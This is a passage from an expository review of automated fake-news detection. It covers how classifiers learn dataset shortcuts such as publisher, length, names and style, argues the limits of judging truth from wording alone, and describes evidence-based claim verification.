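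This fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that deeper, nonlinear networks are more prone to shortcuts. However, the experiment tested only one small transformer with standard settings, so it does not show that larger models, or models trained differently, would fail in the same way.

Verma trained three classifiers on all of ISOT and tested them on 1,267 of the PolitiFact-graded statements in LIAR. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, where guessing would give 0.5. All three were less accurate than labeling every statement real, which would have been right 56% of the time.

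This is the most striking result in the audit, but it reflects two changes at once. LIAR's statements come from different sources than ISOT's articles, and they average 18 words compared with 415. A classifier that had learned something useful about whole articles might still fail on single sentences. The result does show that scoring 99% on ISOT is not evidence that a classifier can judge short political claims.

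### Recognising publishers, people and events

A more direct test is to keep whole publishers out of the training set. Verma couldn't do this because his copy of ISOT doesn't record which site each fake article came from. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues did it in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021), using the 2018 version of NELA, which collects articles from many outlets and labels them by publisher. They trained RoBERTa, a transformer larger than DistilBERT, on titles and article text. It was 96.9% accurate with a random split, but average accuracy fell to 80.4% when no publisher appeared in both the training and test sets.

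That average covers five ways of dividing the publishers, and accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%. The model did best on sites that resembled training sites with the same label. Zhou and colleagues expect new unreliable sites to behave differently from old ones, in which case accuracy in use could be near the bottom of that range.

They also ran an experiment to separate recognising a publisher from judging its reliability. They shuffled the labels among publishers, so a careful newspaper might be labelled "unreliable", but gave all articles from the same site the same label. The labels no longer reflected reliability, so a model could predict them only by recognising the site. On a random split, RoBERTa predicted them with 95.0% accuracy.

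Verma's test sounds similar but has the opposite effect. He shuffled the labels among individual articles, which also breaks the link between publisher and label. The AUC of his classifier fell to 0.497, about what guessing would give. This confirms that his testing code wasn't itself leaking the answers.

The test with shuffled publishers shows that a model can score about 95% by recognizing sites alone. A model trained on the correct labels seems to also learn something that unreliable sites have in common, since its accuracy on new publishers is 80.4%, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

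The classifier adds little, though, for publishers that someone has already rated. Zhou and colleagues point out that a platform could keep a list of unreliable sites. A classifier is needed for sites not on the list, and the relevant figure for those is the 80.4%.

Names of people can also act as shortcuts. FakeNewsNet takes its labels from fact-checks of individual stories by PolitiFact and GossipCop, a site that checked celebrity news. Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the headlines alone. The five words that most strongly predicted the label "unreliable" were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "jennifer". The model was about 78% accurate, while a BERT transformer that also received the article text reached only 81%.

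The researchers trace this entity bias to which stories fact-checkers select. Most of the unreliable articles have clickbait titles about celebrities, whereas the reliable ones cover a wider range of subjects. A classifier trained on these articles would therefore count Brad Pitt's name as evidence against a correct report that he has a new film. Labelling each story separately does not remove such shortcuts, because someone still has to choose which stories to check.

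Rumour collections have a similar problem with events. In PHEME, a collection of Twitter rumours, the five largest events account for 96% of the items, according to *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022). If a developer splits the tweets at random, tweets about the same event end up in both the training and test sets. A place name or hashtag can then predict the label of a test tweet, but it won't help with tweets about a new event.

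Such keywords are common enough that *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) provides an automated tool to find them. It flags six datasets of claims and six of longer texts. It warns about TruthSeeker 2023, the large set of tweets based on PolitiFact verdicts, because a model trained on it could learn false generalisations about politicians.

### Article length

A classifier can also use article length as a shortcut. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) examined two collections of Urdu news. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. The difference comes from how people collected the articles, as many of the real ones are brief news dispatches. In the other collection, Notri-Fact, both classes average between 160 and 170 words.

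Haroon trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, on Ax-to-Grind. The model had an F1 score of 0.929 on held-out articles from the same collection. He then ran it on Notri-Fact, where it labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles (99.7%) as fake, although only half are. Haroon's explanation is that the model had learned that long articles are fake, and almost all articles in Notri-Fact are long by the standard of Ax-to-Grind. A model trained on Notri-Fact and tested on Ax-to-Grind was 77% accurate.

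The paper gives the macro F1 score of the failed transfer as 0.005, which can't be right. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and a model that labels everything fake in a balanced collection gets about 0.33. The reported figure matches the F1 score for the "real" class alone. The accuracy of 50.1% is easier to interpret and also shows that the transfer failed, since guessing would do as well.

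Length is a plausible cause of the collapse, but when Haroon cut every article in Ax-to-Grind to at most 50 words and retrained the model, its F1 score fell by only 0.007. Either other cues are strong enough for the model to do without length, or the cut did not fully remove the length cue. Many real articles are already shorter than 50 words, so a text under that limit would still be evidence that the article is real. Running the retrained model on Notri-Fact would have been a better test, but Haroon doesn't report one. Topic and style also differ between the two collections, so length may not be the only cause.

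Haroon found similar failures in English. Models trained on WELFake and tested on ISOT, or vice versa, were about 50% accurate. ISOT's two classes are almost equally long, so length can explain little of what a model learns there. He attributes the failures to ISOT's real articles all coming from Reuters.

### Reversing the link between style and label

The transfer tests change many things at once, whereas the test in *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) isolates one feature at a time. If the feature is sentiment, the training set contains only positive real news and negative fake news, and the test set contains only negative real news and positive fake news. A detector that ignored sentiment should do about as well as before, while one that relied entirely on sentiment would get every test item wrong. Accuracy far below 50% is therefore a sign that a detector has learned the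 shortcut.

The test used 16 datasets, of which 14 were existing collections of fake news, rumours and other misinformation and two were built for the study. One version selected existing texts by sentiment, style, topic or perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. On PHEME, reversing sentiment reduced the accuracy of a detector based on the transformer DeBERTa from 89.7% to 31.0%.

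The effect varied widely, with no change on some datasets and an improvement in the detector on a few. Some test sets seem to have been small, since many of the accuracies are simple fractions such as 50% or 100%. The individual figures therefore deserve less weight than the general pattern of large drops.

In the other version, the researchers controlled the feature directly by having a language model rewrite the texts. The model rewrote both real and fake items so that rewriting itself would not reveal the label. Human annotators judged that the rewritten texts usually kept their truth value. The table gives average accuracy over the 16 datasets for five of the seven detectors. CATCH is one of three detectors designed to resist misleading correlations.

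| Detector | Ordinary test | Sentiment reversed | Tone reversed | Word choice reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, trained | 78.1% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| DeBERTa, trained | 80.2% | 19.2% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| CATCH, trained | 78.2% | 17.0% | 14.9% | 16.1% |
| Mistral, prompted | 53.9% | 51.9% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3, prompted | 58.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% | 56.9% |

Rewriting alone cannot explain these drops. When the researchers asked the language model to imitate writers of different ages or genders, the trained detectors still scored above 73%. Annotators could hardly tell the imitated groups apart, so there was little for a detector to learn.

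Wan and colleagues tested whether fake news detectors had learned to recognise sentiment. They trained DeBERTa to detect fake news using texts with controlled sentiment, then tested it on two sentiment classification datasets. Its accuracy on these rose by up to 26.7%, although they had not trained it for that task. It had learned to recognise sentiment because sentiment predicted the "real" and "fake" labels.

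The test is deliberately extreme because the feature predicts the label perfectly in training, which is rarely true of ordinary news collections. The 7% accuracy therefore does not predict how a detector would perform in use. The test does show that these detectors take the shortcut when one is available, and that a design meant to resist shortcuts gives only limited protection.

The two prompted language models were much more stable, but their accuracy was not far above 50%. Wan and colleagues suggest that such models may capture deeper meaning. A simpler explanation is that they were not trained on the texts that linked style to the label, so they could not learn that link. Their stability is therefore weak evidence that they were judging truth, especially given their low accuracy.

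Both models are also small and dated. *LiveFact* (2026) tests 18 newer models with up to a trillion parameters on recent news. Qwen3-235B, one of the larger ones, has accuracy and F1 scores that average about 72%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the scores of the two small models are a poor guide to what prompted models can do.

Wan and colleagues built two datasets from questions with known answers, such as when someone last walked on the moon. They turned each question into a statement with either the correct answer or a wrong one. The statements contain almost nothing except a factual claim, with little sentiment or house style. Detectors that did well on ordinary datasets were only slightly better than guessing on these two.

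The researchers also tried to remove the shortcuts by having a language model paraphrase or summarise every text before both training and classification. With word choice reversed, paraphrasing raised BERT's average accuracy from 7.0% to 63.4%. With sentiment reversed, summarising raised it from 9.1% to 40.0%. Both results were still below the 78.1% accuracy on the ordinary test, and rewriting slightly lowered accuracy when there was no strong shortcut to remove.

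### How common the problem is

The best evidence that the problem extends beyond ISOT and a few other collections comes from Xiao and Mayer's review of 248 papers published between 2009 and 2024. About 70% of the papers that report performance give an accuracy above 80% on at least one task. Yet every method for classifying whole articles used a proxy, such as sentiment or writing style, instead of checking the facts. Fewer than 10% of all the methods were tested on current data, and fewer than 5% in real time.

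Some of the shortcuts classifiers learn have nothing to do with language. One system classified websites partly by technical features such as hosting. All the real news sites in its training data were online, but only 34% of the misinformation sites were. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise dead websites, which would not help it detect misinformation sites that are still publishing.

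Xiao and Mayer then reran three published systems:

- **Articles.** A neural network by Nasir and colleagues was 99.5% accurate on ISOT but only 52.1% accurate on FA-KES, the collection about the war in Syria. Calling every article there true would give about 53%. On new articles from May 2023, all of them true, it was right about 73% of the time for Reuters and 67% for *The New York Times*. The difference between the two outlets was not statistically significant. When the researchers made half of the articles false without changing the house style, accuracy was about 50%.
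- **Accounts.** TrollMagnifier, by Saeed and colleagues, looks for Reddit accounts that behave like known Russian trolls. It uses six counts of interactions with those trolls. Only one of them, the number of comments on posts where trolls had also commented, consistently gave an accuracy above 60% by itself. The system needs a list of known trolls and cannot detect a new kind of behaviour.
- **Websites.** Baly and colleagues combined text with web traffic, web addresses and social media data to rate 1,066 news sites for factuality and political bias. Text features alone did about as well as the full set in 11 of 12 comparisons. In practice, the system was mostly a text classifier.

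The ISOT result for the Nasir network is especially useful because it agrees with Verma's audit, which used a different classifier and a different set of new test articles.

The review favours highly cited papers, and its main analysis leaves out detectors based on large language models. Xiao and Mayer could rerun only systems whose code and data they could obtain, and fewer than 30% of their attempts to get both succeeded. Their three cases support the pattern in the wider review but are too few to show how often published results would fail.

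### Cheap checks for shortcuts

Most of these problems are easy to look for. Verma's whole study of linear classifiers ran in about twelve minutes on one ordinary processor. The table lists checks from Verma, Haroon, and Zhou and colleagues.

| Check | Warning sign |
| --- | --- |
| Train on subject, date or other metadata without the text | The score is high |
| Train on 1% or 2% of the articles | The score is close to the full result |
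| Search for test articles that also occur in the training set | There are more than a few |
| List the strongest words in a linear model | They are names, image credits or datelines |
| Compare the linear model with a large transformer | The two scores are nearly equal |
| Compare the average length of real and fake articles | One class is much longer |
| Shuffle the labels among publishers and retrain | The score stays high |
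| Keep whole publishers, topics or events out of training | The score falls sharply |
| Train on one collection and test on another, in both directions | Nearly every article gets the same label |

Some of these checks can give false alarms. A program can learn to distinguish French from English with a few hundred examples, without relying on a shortcut. A high score from little data is suspicious here only because judging whether news is true ought to be hard. Similarly, a linear model could match a transformer because individual words really are good evidence for the task.

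Checks for shortcuts can also miss them. A list of the words that most influence a classifier will reveal celebrity names but may not reveal a house style that consists of thousands of weak cues. Splitting training and test data by date is particularly unreliable. Zhou and colleagues tested models trained on news from 2018 on each month of 2019 and found no clear decline in performance, although the same models did much worse on publishers they had not been trained on. They still recommend also splitting by date, because a longer gap or a major event such as the COVID-19 pandemic might have more effect.

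Keeping the publishers in the training and test sets separate is probably the most informative check. It requires a record of each article's publisher, which some datasets lack. The check should be repeated with different splits of the publishers, because results range from below 60% to above 90%, and a single split could make the same model look useless or excellent. Developers should also report the false positive rate at the threshold they intend to use, because a model that ranks articles well can still wrongly flag many of them.

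A classifier could pass all these checks even if its output did not depend on whether a story was true. Unreliable publishers may share habits, such as sensational headlines, that carry over to new sites, topics and collections. A classifier that relied on these habits would help find such publishers, but it would still flag their accurate stories and miss a false story written in the style of Reuters.

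## Whether wording alone can show that a story is false

A classifier that has learned shortcuts might learn something better from a better dataset. But there is also an argument that no dataset would be good enough, because a story's text doesn't settle whether the story is true:

1. Whether a story is true depends on what happened as well as on what the story says.
2. A content-only classifier receives only the story's text.
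3. Two stories with the same text therefore get the same score.
4. Two stories can have the same text even though one is true and the other is false.
5. So the classifier must misjudge at least one of them.

Suppose a news agency correctly reports on 5 March 2026 that "the central bank raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a point on Thursday". On 9 April, also a Thursday, the bank leaves the rate unchanged, but a hoaxer posts the same sentence. A content-only classifier has to give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

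Some systems give different outputs for the same text. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, reran the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 on 249 true articles that it had called fake, and it changed its verdict on 94 of them. This random variation doesn't help a classifier detect false stories, because it is unrelated to the events a story reports.

A better reply is that the hoax works only because "Thursday" is vague. If the sentence gives the full date, all copies of it are true or all are false. The argument then has to compare the actual case with a possible one in which the bank's committee voted the other way on 5 March and a hoaxer still wrote the same dated sentence. If the developer finished training the classifier in February, it gives the sentence the same score in both cases.

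If training continued into April, the score could differ, because the training text may have included other reports of the decision. The classifier's weights would then store some evidence about what the bank did. The argument is therefore strongest for events that happened after training, which is the usual case with news. It doesn't apply to errors that are visible in the text itself. For example, a story that describes a rise from 4% to 4.25% as half a point contradicts itself, whatever the bank did.

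The argument is valid, but it establishes less than it may seem to. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a story with text $x$ is false, and $P(x)$ the probability of meeting that text. The lowest error rate that any content-only classifier can reach is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\min\{q(x),\ 1-q(x)\}$$

If a text is equally likely to be true or false, a classifier that sees only its wording will be wrong about it half the time. But if most texts are nearly always true or nearly always false, the lowest possible error across all texts is close to zero. The five steps prove only that the error can't be exactly zero when the same wording is true in one case and false in another, which is compatible with 98% accuracy. How well wording predicts truth in actual news is an empirical question.

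### Tracking and reliable indication

In a town where it rains on 80% of November days, someone who checks only the calendar and forecasts rain every day that month will be right 80% of the time. But they forecast rain on the dry days too. A barometer, by contrast, would probably read higher before a dry day.

Philosophers say that a belief tracks the truth if the person would not have held it had it been false. Robert Nozick made the idea famous in 1981 by using it to define knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations*. A classifier's verdict of "real" tracks the truth of a story if the verdict would have been different had the story been false. A reliable indicator, by contrast, only has to be right often enough. It also doesn't have to be a cause, just as a calendar or a barometer can help predict rain without causing it.

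The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the value of an indicator. If $F$ means that a story is false and $T$ that it is true, then

$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{flag})}{P(T \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{P(F)}{P(T)} \times \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid F)}{P(\text{flag} \mid T)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means a flag doesn't change the odds that a story is false, and a ratio of 10 means it multiplies them by ten.

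A classifier that recognises publishers flags an unreliable site's true stories along with its false ones. A "real" verdict on news agency copy has the same weakness. Suppose an agency correctly reports that a bank has changed its rate, and the classifier labels the story real. If the bank had kept its rate unchanged, an honest reporter would have written that instead, and the classifier would presumably have passed that story too. Both verdicts would be right only because the reporter had checked.

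Wording could indicate that a story is false if it depends on what the author knows. An author who invents a rate rise knows that it didn't happen, and this knowledge might affect how they write. This is probably the best defence of content-only classifiers, but it requires that the author knows the truth and chooses the words, and that lying changes those words in a way a classifier can learn.

### Do liars write differently?

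*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) reviews several psychological theories predicting that lying changes people's wording. Lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so liars may write shorter and simpler sentences, with fewer words such as "but" and "except" that draw contrasts. They may avoid "I" and "me" to distance themselves from the lie. Memories of real events may contain more sights, sounds, places and times than invented ones. Liars may also leave out names and times that somebody could check.

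These theories seem to fit people describing their own experiences better than they fit news. News reports rarely contain "I", and a reporter who repeats a false press release in good faith isn't lying.

Jayson Blair of *The New York Times* published both real and invented stories, which makes his work an unusually good test. *The Language of Fake News*, a book on forensic linguistics, compares the grammar of the two groups and finds clear differences. The real stories are denser in information and express more conviction. House style can't explain the result, since the author and the newspaper are the same. However, Blair is only one writer, and a difference between two groups of articles doesn't show how often a classifier would judge a new article correctly.

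Liars may not all share the same language habits. *UNIDECOR* (2023) compares linguistic features with deception labels in 14 datasets and finds no cue that is consistent across them. The word "I" is expected to be rarer in lies, but in eight of the datasets it was associated with deception. One suggested explanation is that people lie for different purposes and with different amounts at stake.

Velutharambath and her co-authors suspected that earlier successes came from the way researchers had collected their data. They asked participants to argue for a given statement and recorded what each one believed. A text counted as deceptive if its author argued against their own belief, whether or not the statement was true. Someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth but argues the opposite is being deceptive, although what they write is correct.

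In the three collections the researchers built this way, one in English and two in German, no linguistic feature had a statistically significant correlation with deception, and classifiers did about as well as guessing. On an older dataset of honest and dishonest opinions, the trained models had F1 scores between 0.7 and 0.8, so the methods could find patterns where they existed.

The participants had little to lose, whereas a reporter who invents a story risks their career and may leave more traces of lying in the text. The result therefore doesn't cancel out the evidence about Blair, but it makes it unlikely that liars share one style that a classifier could learn from some people and recognise in everyone else. Even a perfect lie detector would miss false stories whose writers believe them.

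### A shared rhetoric

False stories could also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the psychology of lying. For instance, people who write to attract clicks or stir up anger may exaggerate on any topic. If so, a classifier trained on some topics should also work on others.

O'Brien, Latessa and colleagues (2018) tested whether wording alone can show that a story is false. They collected fake articles from 244 blacklisted websites and real ones from *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*, all published within a month of the 2016 American election. They removed giveaways such as author names and "Share on Facebook", which left 16,400 articles. They trained a neural network on the articles that didn't contain the word "Trump" and tested it on the 4,416 that did.

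The network classified 87.7% of the Trump articles correctly, compared with 93.5% in an ordinary test on familiar topics. The researchers traced its outputs back to groups of three words to find out what it relied on. They describe a subtle tendency in the fake articles to exaggerate and use strong words to catch attention.

This is evidence that some patterns carry over to a new topic, but those patterns may be specific to the publishers. The researchers withheld a topic from training but did not withhold any publishers, so every real article in both training and testing came from the same two newspapers. Most of the real articles came from *The Guardian*, and the published list of words that pointed towards "real" includes "sombre", a British spelling. The topic was also not entirely new, since the training set still contained articles about Hillary Clinton and the same election.

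*A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) came closer to separating the publisher from the story. The researchers used 1,627 articles that journalists at BuzzFeed had checked claim by claim. The articles came from nine political publishers, of which three were mainstream, three were hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) on the left and three were hyperpartisan on the right. The researchers counted an article as fake if the journalists rated it mostly false or a mixture of true and false. The table leaves out 64 articles that made no factual claim.

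| Publishers | Mostly true | Fake | Share fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 806 | 8 | 1% |
| Hyperpartisan, left | 182 | 66 | 27% |
| Hyperpartisan, right | 276 | 225 | 45% |

Style predicted fairly well whether an article was hyperpartisan, with an F1 score of 0.78, even for publishers that were not in the training data. A classifier trained only on right-wing and mainstream articles still recognised 74% of the left-wing ones, so the two sides appear to share a writing style.

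Hyperpartisan style is also a useful sign of falsehood. A program that flagged all hyperpartisan articles, and only those, would catch 97% of the fakes, and 39% of the articles it flagged would be fake, compared with 19% of all checked articles in the collection. It would also flag 458 mostly true articles.

Potthast and colleagues then looked only at hyperpartisan articles and tried to separate the fake ones from the real ones by style. The better of their two style classifiers had an F1 score of 0.46, whereas calling every article fake would have given 0.56. Of the articles it flagged as fake, 43% were fake, compared with 39% of all the hyperpartisan articles, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. So in this collection, style indicated the kind of publisher but added very little about whether an article was true.

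The collection is small and the classifiers were simple, using features such as short word sequences and readability scores, so a stronger model might do better. *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection* (2025) reports that models built on stylistic features transferred better than models built on the words themselves. That supports the idea of a shared rhetoric, though again the style may be that of the publishers.

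### True and false sentences from the same language model

Language models weaken the link between what an author knows and how a text reads. A person who wants to deceive can have a model write the text, and the model would use the same style for an honest user.

Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, built two tests of this possibility. They used Grover, a news language model with its own detector of machine-written articles, and trained the detector separately for each test.

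For the first test, the researchers took CNN articles that came with questions and had Grover add an answer to the end of each article. They threw out the nonsensical answers, 29% of the total, and labelled the rest true or false by hand. An honest user would keep only the true additions and a malicious user only the false ones, so the detector had to tell true additions from false ones.

For the second test, they altered *New York Times* articles by deleting some instances of "not" or "no" and inserting the same number elsewhere. Another language model, GPT-2, helped choose places where the insertions would read naturally. The total number of negations stayed the same, so the detector couldn't succeed by counting them.

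Schuster and colleagues also checked whether the detector could recognise machine-written text at all. The table gives its results on both kinds of task.

| Task | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human article or machine-written article | 94% | 0.94 |
| Human article or article with one machine-written sentence | 95% | 0.94 |
| Human answer or machine-written answer | 83% | 0.83 |
| True or false machine-written answer | 71% | 0.71 |
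| Original article or two altered negations | 53% | 0.53 |
| Original article or six altered negations | 65% | 0.65 |
| Original article or ten altered negations | 65% | 0.63 |

The detector could pick up changes as small as one machine-written sentence in a human article, but only after extra training on examples. Without that training, its accuracy on the same task was 37%.

The true-or-false test is useful because Grover wrote each answer before anybody decided whether to keep it, so the user's intention couldn't have affected the wording. The 71% accuracy must come from something else, and answer length explains part of it. An answer counted as false if it contained at least one false statement, which made false answers longer on average. A program that used only the length of the answer was 56% accurate, and the detector's accuracy on short false answers was 62%.

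Some false answers may also have conflicted with the article itself. In one example, Grover named an opponent of Argentina's president when the question was who had appealed for dialogue and respect. The correct answer was the president, Cristina Fernandez, whom the article describes as open to dialogue. A careful reader might notice the error without outside evidence.

The result for two altered negations is close to guessing, but the labels there are less certain because some of the "fake" articles may have contained no new falsehood. The researchers found that the added negation changed the meaning in only 60% of the altered articles that human volunteers had taken for originals.

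The researchers also gave about 100 of the machine-written answers to volunteers. One volunteer, who had only the text, got an F1 score of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. Another, who could look things up, got 0.84. With one person in each condition, the gap between their scores could partly reflect who the volunteers were, but it is what we would expect from the argument about identical texts.

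Grover and GPT-2 are old models. Newer ones write better and make fewer factual mistakes, but this wouldn't obviously make their false sentences easier to spot. The central point doesn't depend on the model's quality, because a user can choose between true and false sentences after any model has written them.

### How detectors treat machine-written news

News organisations also use language models to draft accurate articles. A detector that has learned to associate machine-written text with falsehood will flag these.

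In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten transformers on real articles written by people and fake articles written by both people and ChatGPT. When tested on held-out articles, mostly about celebrities, the transformer RoBERTa-large detected 99.9% of ChatGPT's fakes but 78% of the human ones. The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. RoBERTa-large classified 24% of the paraphrases correctly, and the best of the ten transformers classified 58% correctly.

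The training data had contained no true articles written by a machine, so ChatGPT authorship perfectly predicted that an article was fake. When the researchers added paraphrased true articles to the training set, RoBERTa-large's accuracy on such articles rose to 91%. Its accuracy on human-written fakes also rose, from 78% to 84%. Better training data can reduce this error.

A follow-up, *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023), gives more support to the defenders of content-only classifiers. A detector trained only on human-written news separated real from fake machine-written news almost as well as it separated real from fake human-written news. Its training data contained no examples of ChatGPT's style, so it couldn't have relied on a learned association between that style and falsehood.

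But this result may be less impressive, because the detector could have used the articles' topics. ChatGPT wrote each fake article from the title and description of a human-written fake in the same collection, and paraphrased real articles for the other class, so the machine-written articles probably kept the topics of the originals.

The same researchers also varied the training mix. In one version, half the real articles were machine-written and all the fake ones were written by people, and the detector caught 80% of the human fakes but only 20% of the machine-written ones. Machine-written style, which had counted as a sign of falsehood in the earlier study, now counted as a sign of truth. Which association a detector learns depends on who was using language models when the data was collected, and that can change quickly.

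### Changing the claim or changing the style

If a detector's verdict depends on what a story claims, then reversing the claim should often reverse the verdict. *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models* (Flores and Hao, 2022) tested this on BERT classifiers, one trained on LIAR's short political statements and another on a Kaggle collection of news articles. The researchers used a script to add or remove "not" after verbs such as "is" and "should". They also took true statements about American politicians and replaced each name with a random one from the opposing party, using only statements that the swap would make false.

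| Change | LIAR, verdicts changed | Kaggle, verdicts changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negate sentences | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Swap politicians between parties | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Remove words such as "totally" | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Removing "totally" doesn't change whether a statement is true, and the verdict correctly stayed the same. But the other edits had little effect either, so this result isn't very reassuring.

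The Kaggle classifier was 98.8% accurate on its ordinary test but barely responded to negation. The LIAR classifier responded more, but it was only 57.5% accurate, so some of its changed classifications may be little better than random. The negation script also misses many sentences, and negating a few sentences in a long article doesn't necessarily make the article false. Even so, 0.3% is very low for a program that is supposed to respond to an article's content.

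This failure is worse than the one in the argument about identical texts, where the classifier cannot succeed because nothing in the text has changed. In this case the text was edited, and a person who knew the facts would notice the change. BERT could have learned some of those facts from its earlier training on books and Wikipedia.

Other researchers have done the opposite and changed the style while trying to keep the claims. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) prompted three small language models to judge articles rewritten by GPT-3.5. Fake news was rewritten in the style of a respected newspaper or broadcaster, and real news in the style of a tabloid. In the most damaging version of the test, all three models did worse than guessing while remaining confident. The researchers point out that the rewritten articles may be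 so unusual that the models would do badly with them on any task.

The evidence on more capable models is more mixed. Lai tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on true articles from GossipCop, without giving them access to outside sources. GPT-5.2 classified 20.9% of the entertainment stories as fake, compared with 12.1% of the hard news stories, which cover subjects such as politics and crime. The figures for DeepSeek were 17.5% and 7.4%. The other two models made few such errors and showed no clear difference between the genres.

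Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 entertainment stories as hard news, which should have closed the gap if style alone explained it. DeepSeek classified 10% of the stories as fake both before and after the rewrite, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22% to 32%. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result counts against the idea that these models classify stories as fake merely because of a gossipy tone.

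These results don't show that the models were checking the facts. The stories are several years old, so a model may have been trained on later reports about them. A low rate of false positives can also come from calling nearly everything real. Lai found that DeepSeek caught about half of the fake entertainment stories.

Lai coded the reasons DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 gave for 85 of their false positives. In 29 of them, the main reason was that nobody could verify a claim about someone's private life. That is a fair point about a text with no outside evidence, but it is a reason to withhold judgement, and the prompt allowed only "real" or "fake".

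### Which version of the argument survives

Wording carries some information about truth. Blair's invented stories differed from his real ones, and hyperpartisan articles were far more likely to be fake than mainstream ones. A content-only classifier can also be accurate. If all false stories came from a few sites with a recognisable style, it could catch nearly all of them.

If a story describes events after a classifier's training and contains no errors visible in the text, the classifier's score can depend on what happened only if what happened affected the wording. When a reporter copies a false press release in good faith, or a hoaxer picks a false sentence from a language model's output, the wording may be the same as it would be if the story were true. In that case, a larger network or more training data won't help the classifier detect the falsehood.

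Fact-checkers could still use classifiers to decide what to check first, as Potthast and colleagues suggest for their detector of hyperpartisan style. A flag from the detector that separated true from false machine-written answers with 71% accuracy multiplies the odds of falsehood by about 2.6. If one story in ten is false and that multiplier stays the same, a flagged story has about a 22% chance of being false. That is enough to justify checking flagged stories before unflagged ones, but not telling readers that they are false.

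The ratio may change, because writers can adopt new styles and tools. The only way to find out whether it has is to check a sample of recent stories, flagged and unflagged, against evidence from outside the text.

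## Checking claims against evidence

With evidence-based verification, a program can give the same sentence different verdicts when the facts differ, because the documents it finds differ too. This works only if the program finds the right documents and bases its verdict on their content. Several systems have scored well even though their verdicts did not depend on the content of the documents.

### One claim from start to finish

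*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition between verification systems. AVeriTeC is a collection of real claims that fact-checking organisations have checked. One claim, from the American congressman Morgan Griffith in November 2020, is "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years."

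The program first has to find a claim that evidence could settle. Griffith's sentence qualifies because it is about measurable quantities, whereas "America should be proud of its climate record" is a value judgement. The claim also has to make sense out of context. If Griffith had said "we've brought them down", the program would have to work out what "we" and "them" meant. The program also needs the claim's date, because "previous years" covers different years in 2020 and in 2026. AVeriTeC's annotators do all this by hand, so scores on the collection don't measure how well a program would find claims in a raw article.

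The program then searches for documents. Using the claim itself as the query often fails because evidence such as a table of emissions doesn't repeat a politician's words. Akhtar and colleagues report that, for 20 AVeriTeC claims, searching with the claim found complete evidence for 6, machine-written questions for 9, and questions written by human annotators for 16. For Griffith's claim, the annotators asked what total emissions were in 2007, when they dropped, and whether they rose after 2017.

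A search may return thousands of passages, and the program has to rank them. One method favours passages that share rare words with the query. Another turns the query and each passage into vectors and favours passages whose vectors are close to the query's, so "carbon output fell" can match "reducing emissions". Many systems combine the two. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, use a version of this common rule:

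$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{60 + r_1(d)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_2(d)}$$

Here $r_1(d)$ and $r_2(d)$ are the positions of passage $d$ in the two rankings. A passage that comes third in both rankings gets a score of 0.0317, slightly more than one that comes first in one ranking and tenth in the other (0.0307).

Next, a language model judges how each of the best passages bears on the claim. The annotators' sources give American emissions of 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017. Neither figure supports the claim by itself, but together they show a fall of about 12%. A third source estimates that carbon dioxide emissions rose by 3.4% in 2018, which counts against the claim.

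In the system Pavlíček and colleagues tested, a language model combines these judgements by weighing all the passages together. A simple vote would be a poor method, since ten websites that copied the same false report would outvote one official statistic. Fixed rules then check the model's answer. A verdict of "supported" stands only if the model marked at least one passage as supporting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. If it marked passages on both sides, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence".

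Finally, the program writes up the verdict with its reasons and sources. AVeriTeC has four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The annotators gave Griffith's claim the last of these. Because the verdict comes with figures, a reader could reasonably object to it. Even if all greenhouse gases had risen by 3.4% in 2018, emissions would still have been about 9% lower than in 2007, so the claim seems literally true.

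### Verdicts that did not need the claim or the evidence

FEVER, from 2018, was the first large test collection for this task. Its annotators wrote about 185,000 claims using Wikipedia and labelled them as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A program should need both the claim and the Wikipedia sentences to predict the label.

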